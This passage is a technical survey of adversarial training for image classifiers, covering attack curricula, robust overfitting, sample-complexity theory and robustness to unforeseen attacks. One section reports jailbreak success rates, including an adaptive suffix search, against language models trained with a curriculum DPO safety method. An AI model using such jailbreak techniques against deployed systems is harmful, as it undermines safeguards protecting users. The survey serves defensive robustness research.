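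The number of test attacks can't explain the difference either. Cai and colleagues required an image to survive many attacks, which should have lowered their figure rather than raised it. Quantisation is the most likely explanation. Wang and colleagues describe their baseline only as PGD with a growing number of steps, and its 42.28% is close to the 41% that Cai and colleagues measured for lessons without quantisation. Determining whether the quantised model was truly more robust would require testing it against an attack designed for quantisation.

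Both papers appeared before AutoAttack. *Ignition Phase*, by a different team (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), later compared curriculum training with fixed PGD training under standardised tests. The curriculum often improved clean accuracy but did not consistently improve robustness.

### Using FOSC to set the schedule

Wang and colleagues argued in 2019 that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's difficulty, because extra steps can overshoot a good perturbation. They evaluated the curriculum's attacks with FOSC, which measures how much an attack could still improve to first order. Images attacked with the same number of steps varied widely in their FOSC values and in how hard they were for the defender.

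Judging by FOSC, ordinary PGD training also seems too demanding at the start. FOSC values were much lower at epoch 10 of 120 than at epochs 60 and 100, so the attack came closer to solving the inner maximisation early on, when the network had learned little. Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was overfitting to these early attacks. To test this, they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and left the rest of the training unchanged. The final network was more robust, and the late attacks also improved, with the share that had a FOSC below 0.1 rising from under 30% to over 35%.

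Their dynamic adversarial training turns this finding into a schedule. In epoch t, PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC falls below a threshold:

$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\; 0\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, the starting threshold c_max was 0.5 and T′ was 100 epochs, so the threshold was 0.3 at epoch 40 and zero from epoch 100. While the threshold was above zero, PGD needed only a few steps to reach it on images that were easy to attack, and more on difficult ones. From epoch 100, PGD normally used all ten of its steps.

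On a small eight-layer network, the dynamic schedule raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.0% to 42.4% and clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2%. Increasing the number of attack steps during training improved clean accuracy about as much, to 72.4%, but barely changed accuracy under 20-step PGD, which was 40.1%. Starting with weak attacks was enough to improve clean accuracy on this network, but improving robustness required closer control of the attack. Both schedules tended to help less when Wang and colleagues trained and tested with a smaller ε of 2/255, which makes the inner maximisation easier to solve.

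Wang and colleagues also reported gains of about six points against attacks transferred from another network. These gains mostly reflect differences in accuracy on clean images, since each model's accuracy under the transferred attacks stayed within about 1.3 points of its clean accuracy.

### Stopping soon after the attack succeeds

A schedule can also depend on the defender's mistakes. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Friendly Adversarial Training, which runs PGD until the defender misclassifies the image and then allows τ more steps. If the defender never makes a mistake, PGD runs to its usual step limit. Setting τ to that limit gives ordinary PGD training.

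The two-input classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the point (1, 0.5) a margin of 1.5, and each PGD step of size 0.2 reduces that margin by 0.6. The margin falls to 0.9, 0.3 and then −0.3, where the prediction becomes wrong and the attack with τ = 0 stops. With ε = 0.8, ordinary PGD would take another step and reach −0.9, well inside the region of the other class.

Zhang and colleagues argued that pushing examples so far into another class's region makes training needlessly difficult. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of one of its later layers. Ordinary PGD mixed the two classes, which they called cross-over mixture, whereas stopping PGD early left them largely separate. With early stopping, the attack gets harder without a preset schedule, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. In their runs, the average number of steps rose gradually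 over training and jumped when they lowered the learning rate.

As τ rose, clean accuracy fell, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at around τ = 2. On CIFAR-10, fixed PGD training broke down when the perturbation limit ε exceeded about 0.06 (15/255), but most versions with early stopping still worked. This is evidence that early stopping makes optimisation easier, because fixed training failed even against the attacks used in training.

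The following results are for Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, all tested with ε = 8/255. Zhang and colleagues took the other methods' figures from Wang and colleagues, so the table includes no independent replication of the earlier curricula.

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | 20-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with a fixed number of steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Rising number of PGD steps | 77.4% | 57.2% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
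| Falling FOSC threshold | 85.0% | 63.5% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly training, ε = 8/255 | 89.3% | 65.5% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly training, ε = 16/255 | 87.0% | 65.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

The gains shrink as the test attack gets stronger. Lowering the FOSC threshold during training added 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under 20-step PGD and only 0.5 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Friendly training with the usual ε added 9.4 points under FGSM but almost nothing under the other two attacks, so its main benefit was two points of clean accuracy. Doubling the training ε improved robustness more, with a gain of 1.9 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Increasing the number of steps during training lowered clean accuracy by ten points on this large network, although it had raised it by six on the small one.

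This pattern is a reason to test such models with stronger attacks. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) argues that the training images used in friendly training and similar methods may be too closely fitted to PGD and too weak to prepare a model for AutoAttack.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they combined early stopping with TRADES, which penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. With the usual ε, clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.6%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 56.6% to 56.0%.

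### Raising the perturbation budget

All the schedules so far change how well the attack searches within a fixed perturbation budget ε, but a schedule can instead change ε itself. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, tried this on UCF101, a set of 13,320 videos of 101 kinds of human action. They trained one network with the budget rising from 0 to 12 and another with it falling from 12 to 0, then tested both with PGD at budgets up to 15.

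At a test budget of 15, larger than any in training, accuracy was 17.2% when the attack budget rose during training and 5.4% when it fell. This comparison unfairly favours the rising schedule, because the falling one ended on clean videos, which gave the network time to lose its robustness to strong attacks. Training with a fixed budget of 12 is a fairer comparison. It gave 12.1% accuracy at a test budget of 15 and 34.3% on clean videos, compared with 17.2% and 61.1% for the rising schedule.

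This is some of the clearest evidence that a curriculum can help beyond its final training budget, but the order of the budgets may not be the main cause. Kinfu and Vidal also trained a network on budgets drawn at random, choosing those with a high current loss more often. Its accuracy at a budget of 15 was 16.0%, only 1.2 points below the rising schedule, so most of the improvement over a fixed budget could have come from varying the budget. The order made more difference on clean videos, where random budgets gave 54.5%. Even the best of these models still misclassified more than four in five videos at the largest test budget.

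Rising budgets can help more when a network has already learned useful features. Developers often take a network pretrained on a large dataset without any attacks and fine-tune it for a new task. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that adversarial training with a fixed budget can undo this advantage. A Swin network, a type of vision transformer, began to learn a new task in the first epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. With attacks of 4/255, it took about 10 epochs to start learning general object categories and more than 30 of the 50 epochs to start telling aircraft models apart. Final accuracy was lower when the delay was longer.

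Their Epsilon-Scheduling trains on clean images for 12 epochs, raises the budget linearly from zero to its target by epoch 37, and then holds it there. On the aircraft task with a target of 4/255, the schedule raised the Swin network's clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and its robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy with the schedule was still 31.4%. Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on Swin networks and on two tasks, but in every case it lowered the scheduled model's robust accuracy by less than 1.5 points, so the gain was not an artefact of a weak test attack.

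Across six networks and five tasks, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy than a fixed budget in 28 of 30 cases at 8/255, but the fixed budget was ahead in nine cases at 4/255. Ngnawé and colleagues also report expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, which the schedule improved in every case. This average includes clean accuracy and accuracy under very small perturbations, so it can rise while accuracy under the full budget falls. For a ConvNeXt network on dog breeds, expected robustness rose from 50.6% to 53.2% although accuracy at 4/255 fell from 31.6% to 26.3%.

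Attack strength has to increase gradually. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched a Swin network from clean images to attacks of 4/255 at epoch 12, its clean accuracy on a car-recognition task ended at 1.9%. Spreading the increase over the next 18 epochs gave 83.0%. Drawing perturbation budgets at random from the start also often failed, because large perturbations could appear before the network had adapted to the task.

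An abrupt switch does not always cause a collapse. *Ignition Phase* describes models that trained first on clean images and then directly on attacks. They were about as robust as models trained on attacks throughout, or more so, and their training took 8% to 25% less computation. The paper also derives a theoretical bound on the final error under attack that depends on the average training error over all rounds and the total change in the attacked data between rounds. The bound gives little support to gradual schedules, because splitting one large change into many small ones does not reduce the total. The derivation also assumes that the error in the last round is no higher than the average, which may be false when the last attack is the hardest.

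A schedule is mostly unnecessary when training starts from a robust network. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated their experiment with networks whose pretraining had included attacks. On the aircraft task at 4/255, the schedule raised a robust Swin network's clean accuracy from 74.0% to 77.2% but lowered its robust accuracy from 56.5% to 49.9%. The large gains in robustness for ordinary pretrained networks therefore seem to come from easier optimisation. When a network already trains well at a fixed budget, training on weaker attacks can leave it less robust.

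### Ordering examples instead of attacks

In language-model safety, a curriculum may not involve attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) orders training pairs from easy to hard for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each pair contains a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. DPO trains the model to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one, using a frozen copy of the model as its reference. No attacker searches for the model's failures during training, so the method is not min-max adversarial training.

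Kumar and colleagues measure difficulty by letting the untrained model answer each request and comparing its answer with the pair. If ŷ is the model's answer, y⁺ the safe one and y⁻ the unsafe one, the score is

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

where e is a numerical representation of an answer's meaning and the cosine measures similarity. A model answer with a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.3 to the unsafe one has a score of 0.5, which makes the pair fairly easy. A negative score marks a hard pair, because the model's own answer is closer to the unsafe one.

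Training has three stages, each using a third of the pairs. Each stage starts with only its easiest pairs and adds harder ones, quickly at first and then more slowly. About half of the stage's pairs are in use after a quarter of the steps, and about 71% at the halfway point. The model trained in each stage becomes the reference for the next.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose built-in safety training other developers had removed. Compared with ordinary DPO, the curriculum lowered the average rate of harmful answers on three unfamiliar sets of requests from 23.5% to 9.9%. The average success rate of five jailbreak attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by only 0.9 to 3.0 points, and the models refused almost no harmless requests.

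Training included none of these attacks, and they were stronger than anything it did include. Three of the five were adaptive and searched for new prompts against each finished model, so the improvement does not come only from resisting old prompts. One of them, a random search over added text, succeeded on 38.3% of requests against the Yi model after ordinary DPO and 5.8% after the curriculum. However, the search tried only 80 rounds of changes for each of 40 harmful requests and never restarted, and Kumar and colleagues treat the resulting success rates as lower bounds.

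Easy-to-hard order explains only part of the improvement. Sorting the pairs alone reduced harmful answers by about 4 points, compared with 13.6 for the full method. Letting the pool grow over a single stage reduced them by 9.7 points. A growing pool changes more than the order, because easy pairs enter it early and the model can train on them more often. When Kumar and colleagues applied the full method to the original releases of the three models, which still had their safety training and gave few harmful answers, the gains were slight.

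## Why does robustness fall on inputs the model has not seen?

A defender can withstand PGD on almost every training image and still fail against the same attack on half of the test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported such a case on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their Wide ResNet fitted the attacked training images completely and correctly labelled about 87% of clean test images, but only 47% of attacked ones. Later work showed that test robustness can also get worse as training continues.

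### Robust overfitting and early stopping

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* followed the decline epoch by epoch. Rice, Wong and Kolter trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%. By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, although robust accuracy on training images was still rising. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets:

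| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, best to final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% to 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% to 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% to 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% to 49.5% |

The ImageNet run continued training a published model, and its results varied widely between epochs. On the other three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so monitoring only clean accuracy and training loss would not have revealed the problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern in individual test images, where those that lost robustness between the best and last checkpoints were still classified correctly when clean. Detecting robust overfitting requires testing robustness on held-out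 images, unlike catastrophic overfitting, which can be detected with a stronger attack on the training images.

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. The developer sets some training images aside, attacks them regularly during training and keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. Rice, Wong and Kolter set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and selected a ResNet-18 checkpoint that had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. The best checkpoint, which they could identify only by using the test set, had 53.3%.

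Early stopping also changed the comparison between TRADES and PGD training. Researchers had regarded TRADES as a substantial improvement, but its published robust accuracy of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint and fell to 49.4% when trained to the end. With early stopping, PGD training reached 57.7% on the same architecture and under the same attack.

No other remedy that Rice, Wong and Kolter tried did clearly better on its own. At the end of training, the ResNet-18 had 44.8% robust accuracy with the best setting of weight decay, which penalises large weights. It had 51.2% with cutout, which masks part of each image, and 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Wider networks were more robust at both the best and the final checkpoint, but a large gap between the two remained at every width. Simply having too many parameters therefore does not explain the decline.

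### Labels that do not suit attacked images

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attributed robust overfitting to the training labels. A standard label assigns a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to all others. When an image lies close to the boundary between two classes and an attacker moves it closer still, such full confidence may be inappropriate. In this account, the network first learns the easier images and later memorises the unsuitable labels of the hard ones, which makes it less robust on new images.

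Networks can memorise attacked images. When Dong and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. PGD training did not converge on these labels at first, but it did converge when they started with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones.

They supported their account with two observations. First, robust overfitting did not occur at small ε, where an attacked image stays close to the original and the label still suits it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) similarly found it less pronounced at ε = 2/255 than at larger values. Second, two networks trained from different random seeds had trouble with largely the same images. The rank correlation between their losses was 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. The difficulty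 therefore comes mostly from the images, but their labels may still be suitable, since unusual images with good labels would also be hard for both networks.

Dong and colleagues proposed temporal ensembling as a remedy. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it, which lets the network remain unsure about hard images. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary PGD, measured under AutoAttack, fell from 47.7% at its best checkpoint to 41.8% at the end of training. With temporal ensembling it fell only from 50.6% to 49.6%. Label smoothing, which softens all labels by the same amount, still allowed a fall from 49.0% to 44.4%. The smaller fall with temporal ensembling than with label smoothing is what one would expect if only some of the labels were unsuitable.

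### When the defender outpaces the attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, objected that networks can also memorise labels in ordinary training, yet rarely overfit there. Dong and colleagues had argued that the labels become unsuitable only under attack, which weakens the objection. But the alternative explanation Wang and colleagues proposed leads to more specific predictions.

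One explanation treats training as a game between defender and attacker and relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to identify a class in clean images but that an attacker can change within the allowed perturbation. Suppose the attacker adds a faint cat-like pattern to a training image of a dog. While the learning rate is high, the defender misclassifies many such images because it cannot fit them. After the learning rate drops, smaller updates let it fit a complicated boundary around individual training images. It learns to label this image a dog, and in doing so learns to associate the cat-like pattern with dogs. An attacker can then make it mistake a new cat for a dog by strengthening a pattern that cats already have.

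Several experiments support this account. When Wang and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.1, test robustness stayed roughly level over a very long run. Robust overfitting began whenever they lowered the rate, and larger drops made it worse. They also saved attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. These checkpoints labelled fewer than 25% of the images correctly if the learning rate had not dropped, but most of them correctly if it had.

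The most telling experiment examined which classes the network confuses. The account predicts that if the network often mistook attacked dogs for cats in training before the drop, it will more often mistake attacked cats for dogs in testing afterwards. Across all pairs of classes, the correlation between these two kinds of error grew after the drop and stayed close to zero without one. Memorising unsuitable labels would not obviously make the errors reverse direction in this way.

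The two accounts also differ on attack strength. Wang and colleagues varied the training attack from no perturbation to 25-step PGD at ε = 20/255. Robust overfitting grew until ε was about 10/255 and then shrank. They explain that weak attacks add few non-robust features for the defender to memorise, while very strong attacks change images so much that the defender cannot memorise them even at a low learning rate. The label account also explains why weak attacks cause little overfitting. But stronger attacks should make more labels unsuitable, so the label account needs a further assumption about what the network can memorise to explain the later decrease.

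Robust overfitting seems to depend more on a low learning rate than on the drop in the rate. Rice, Wong and Kolter observed it on SVHN before any drop, and suspected that their starting rate of 0.01 was already low enough to cause it. This is consistent with the game account, which depends on how closely the defender can fit its training images.

To restore the balance, Wang and colleagues then used a smaller drop in the learning rate and penalised differences between the network's predictions and those of a second network whose weights were a running average of the first one's. With these changes, a ResNet-18 had 51.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 51.2% at the end of training, compared with 47.5% and 42.3% for PGD training. They also tried strengthening the attack after the learning rate dropped. Raising ε to 12/255 reduced overfitting, but raising it to 16/255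 harmed robustness. Adding a stronger attack to the other two changes raised final robust accuracy only from 51.2% to 51.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 81.9% to 78.9%.

This success does not settle which account is right, because the penalty pulls predictions towards those of an averaged network, which softens the training targets much as temporal ensembling does. The accounts may also describe the same event, since a dog with an added cat-like pattern could be an image that does not warrant full confidence in "dog". Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, found that networks were far more certain about attacked training images at the last epoch than at the best epoch, as would be expected under either account.

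### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues asked whether robust learning needs more data even when training works perfectly. They studied an artificial problem with two classes in d dimensions. Points in class +1 scatter around a centre θ*, and points in class −1 around −θ*. The centre has length √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate is Gaussian, and its standard deviation σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

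One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on clean points. If an attacker can change every coordinate by ε, the same error rate requires a number of examples proportional to

$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4)/4, and the result covers values of ε up to 1/4. No learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer examples than a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error of any algorithm is close to 50%, which is no better than always predicting the same class.

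A linear classifier shows where the factor comes from. Suppose its weights are the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. On a new point, the margin is d on average, and the attacker can reduce it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the two-input example earlier. With few examples, noise dominates the weights and each has a size of about σ/√n, where n is the number of examples, so the attacker removes about εdσ/√n. The margin stays positive only if n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d when the noise is at its upper limit. The errors in the weights mostly cancel out on clean points, but the attacker can exploit all of them.

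The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. In a second artificial problem, every coordinate is either −1 or +1, and the classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding, so one example is enough for robust classification too. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images that Schmidt and colleagues needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

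Experiments with training sets of different sizes agreed with the direction of the theory's prediction, since models needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on clean images. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as the training set grew. The theory cannot predict the size of the 50-point gap on CIFAR-10, because real photographs do not follow the Gaussian model and the theory's constants are unspecified. It also has no term for training time, so it does not explain why robustness peaks and then declines during training.

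### A bound that grows with training time

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, did include training time. Their approach considers how much a trained model would change if one training example were replaced. If no such replacement can change the expected loss on any input by more than some amount, the expected gap between training and test loss cannot exceed that amount either. For T training steps of size α on n examples, they proved

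$$\text{expected gap} \;\le\; \Big(2 L L_z\,\varepsilon + \frac{2L^2}{n}\Big)\,\alpha T$$

Here L limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters, and L_z limits how fast the gradient used for training can change with the input. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters and has smoothly changing gradients, and that the steps are small. Deep networks do not have convex losses, but Xiao and colleagues derived a similar bound without convexity for step sizes that shrink over time.

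Only the second term, the usual bound for ordinary training, shrinks as n grows. The first comes from the attack. If L and L_z are both set to 1 for illustration, with ε = 0.03 and n = 50,000, the first term in the bracket is 0.06 and the second is 0.00004. The attack term arises because a small change in the parameters can make a very different perturbation the worst one, which makes the training gradient jump. Dong and colleagues derived a similar jump and blamed it for the failure of PGD training on random labels.

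Longer training reduces the training error but increases this bound, so their sum is lowest at some intermediate point. That gives a theoretical reason for early stopping. But the best stopping time depends on quantities that nobody knows for a real network, so Xiao and colleagues recommend using held-out images to find it.

They tested the theory with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and ε from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger ε, as the theory suggests. The decline was nearly proportional to T at small ε and closer to √T at large ε, the rates in their upper and lower bounds. The theory predicts the direction and approximate shape of the decline, but not its size. It also does not predict the decrease in overfitting that Wang and colleagues found at ε above 10/255, the largest value in these experiments.

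Another limitation is that the bound rests on uniform stability, which, as *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, takes no account of the data distribution. The bound therefore cannot reflect the difference between nearly binary digits and colour photographs that was important in the work of Schmidt and colleagues.

### Larger networks and generated images

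In practice, extra data has helped considerably. Rice, Wong and Kolter added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised the robust accuracy of their best ResNet-18 checkpoint from 53.3% to 59.8% and eliminated severe robust overfitting. Robust accuracy still varied widely between epochs and averaged only 52.9% over the last five, so choosing a checkpoint on held-out images remained useful.

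Developers have since turned to images made by generative models. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0% accuracy. For the same test, an older copy of the RobustBench table lists 59.5% for a 2019 model trained with extra unlabelled images and 60.3% for a 2022 model trained with 10 million synthetic images.

The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. It is a very large Wide ResNet trained with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of real training images in CIFAR-10. The second-ranked entry uses the same network with an added operation, which raises accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.3%, but an attack better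 suited to this model lowers it to 73.1%.

These scores show that robust accuracy on this dataset could rise far above the 47% of 2018. The leading models differ in data, network size and training method, so the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from data and how much from network size. The first term in Xiao and colleagues' upper bound gives no reason to expect such gains from more data, but an upper bound does not rule them out.

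For about one in five test images, even the leading model is correct on the clean image but wrong under attack. Robustness also still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 models were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model on RobustBench, trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 75.2% accuracy on clean images but only 42.7% under attack.

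## Does robustness extend to kinds of attack not used in training?

The CIFAR-10 scores on RobustBench come from attacks that change no colour value by more than 8/255, which is also the usual limit in training. Real attackers might make larger changes, spread them differently over the image, or shift its pixels or colours.

An L∞ limit caps the largest change to any one value. An L2 limit caps the perturbation's ordinary length (the square root of the summed squared changes), an L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, and an L0 limit caps the number of changed pixels. A perturbation can satisfy one of these limits and break another. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within an L∞ limit of 8/255 but gives an L2 length of about 1.74, over three times a common L2 limit of 0.5. An attacker with that L2 limit could change a single value by 0.5, about 16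 times what the L∞ limit permits.

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) tested a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with L∞ attacks of 8/255, against attacks not used in training. Its robust accuracy against the training attack was 47.5%. They then let the attacker choose, for each image, between the training attack and one other. Adding L∞ attacks of 12/255 lowered accuracy to 28.1%, and adding L2 attacks of length 1 lowered it to 24.9%. Adding an attack that shifts pixels slightly lowered it to 4.4%, but adding one that alters colours across the whole image did not lower it. A likely reason is that recolouring, like the training attack, changes each value modestly, while moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values by the full range.

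### The ImageNet-UA benchmark

In 2023 Max Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt Kang's 2019 test of unforeseen attacks as ImageNet-UA, which has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each applies a visible distortion controlled by a set of variables, and PGD searches over those variables instead of the pixels. The Snow attack adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes, Wood overlays a pattern of rings, Elastic warps the image and Kaleidoscope covers it with coloured polygons. Eight of the attacks form the core test, and developers may not train on them.

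The score is the average accuracy over the eight core attacks at medium strength. This is more lenient than scoring each image on the most damaging of the eight. Human raters chose the right label for 91.2% of attacked images and 95.4% of clean ones, so the distortions leave most images recognisable.

| Network and training | Clean images | L∞ PGD, 4/255 | Average over eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
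| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ attacks of 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 attacks of length 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, L∞ attacks of 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no attacks | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no attacks | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training helped the ResNet-50 unevenly. The L2-trained version kept 39.7% accuracy under an attack on the image's JPEG encoding but only 0.3% under Kaleidoscope. Large modern networks that had not been trained on any attack did better than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. DINOv2's lead is doubtful, however, because its L∞ accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0% when Kang and colleagues replaced PGD with two of the attacks in AutoAttack. The eight core attacks also rely on PGD, so a better search might lower DINOv2's 27.7% accuracy on them too.

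Accuracy on random distortions is a poor predictor of these scores. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, a form of data augmentation, classified 60.2% of images correctly when the attack variables were random, but only 3.0% when PGD optimised them. The L2-trained network was less accurate on the random versions, at 43.2%, but more accurate on the optimised ones.

### Variation and a bound on the added loss

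Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal also asked when robustness should transfer. Their source threat model S contains the attacks available in training, and their target threat model T contains all of those and more. The loss under T is therefore at least as high as under S. Any increase adds to the gap in loss between training and test inputs.

They treat a network as a feature extractor h followed by a classifier. The variation of h under a threat model N is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

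$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\right]$$

If the classifier's output changes at most σ times as fast as the features, and the loss at most ρ times as fast as the output, then

$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The clean image and its worst version under T both belong to T(x), so their losses differ by at most ρσ times the largest feature distance in T(x). The clean image also belongs to S(x), so the worst loss under S is at least the clean loss.

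A developer who does not know T cannot measure V(h,T). The bound is therefore useful in training only if there is an expansion function s, meaning an increasing function with s(0) = 0 and V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor h the network could learn. Lowering the variation under S then lowers the bound for T. Without restrictions on h, no such function exists if S contains only the clean image, because V(h,S) is then always zero. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that a linear expansion function exists for linear feature extractors with bounded condition number and attacks limited by L∞, L2 or similar distances. It is unknown whether an expansion function exists for deep networks.

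Their variation regularisation adds V(h,S), weighted by λ, to the adversarial training loss. For the ResNet-18 trained on L∞ attacks, it raised accuracy under the spatial attack from 4.4% to 18.6%, and accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the tested attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%. Accuracy under the training attack rose slightly, to 48.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. The bound did not predict these figures, and Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal concede that it can be quite loose.

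The penalty reduced clean accuracy less in perceptual adversarial training, which limits the attacker by an estimate of how different two images look to people. With a perceptual limit of 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of four attack types from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Doubling the limit without the penalty gave similar accuracy under the worst attack, 27.8%, but lowered clean accuracy to 71.6%.

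### When training on one attack helps or harms against another

The same researchers measured variation on 315 checkpoints of ResNet-18 networks and found the largest ratio of variation under T to variation under S. When they doubled the L∞ limit from 8/255 to 16/255, the ratio was 1.72. Adding L2 attacks of length 0.5 to L∞ attacks of 8/255 gave 1.00, but adding those L∞ attacks to the L2 attacks gave 16.12. Networks with low variation under the L∞ attacks therefore also had low variation under the L2 attacks, but the reverse did not hold. Robustness also transferred poorly from L2 to L∞ attacks. A ResNet-18 trained on L2 attacks of length 0.5 had 6.4% accuracy when the attacker could also use L∞ attacks of 12/255. The ratios were measured only on the networks tested and may not hold for others.

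Some attacks call for opposite defences. Suppose an image has one strong input with the value 1 and 100 weak inputs with the value 0.1. A linear classifier that gives the strong input a weight of 1 and ignores the rest has a margin of 1. So does one that gives each weak input a weight of 0.1 and ignores the strong input. An L∞ attacker with ε = 0.2 can change every input by up to 0.2, which lowers the first margin to 0.8 and the second to −1. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can lower the first margin to −1 by changing only the strong input, but it can lower the second only to 0.8.

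No mixture of the two classifiers withstands both attacks. With a share a of the first and b of the second, the margin stays positive under the L∞ attack only if b is below 0.8a, and under the L1 attack only if b is above a. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that a similar trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting, for spatial changes as well as for different distances.

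Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, looked for such conflicts in a CIFAR-10 network that had already been trained on L∞ attacks. They fine-tuned it on each of 11 attacks for three epochs and recorded the change in accuracy under all 11. Training on attacks limited by L∞, L2 or L1 distance improved robustness to most of the visible distortions, but training on most of those distortions reduced robustness to the distance-limited attacks. Across all 121 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of about 1.3 percentage points.

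### Training on several attacks at once or in sequence

A developer who knows the attacks in advance can train on all of them. The inner maximisation runs every attack on each image and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes. The computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together and reached only 50% robust accuracy on MNIST, partly because of gradient masking. Their combined models were also less robust to each attack than models trained on that attack alone.

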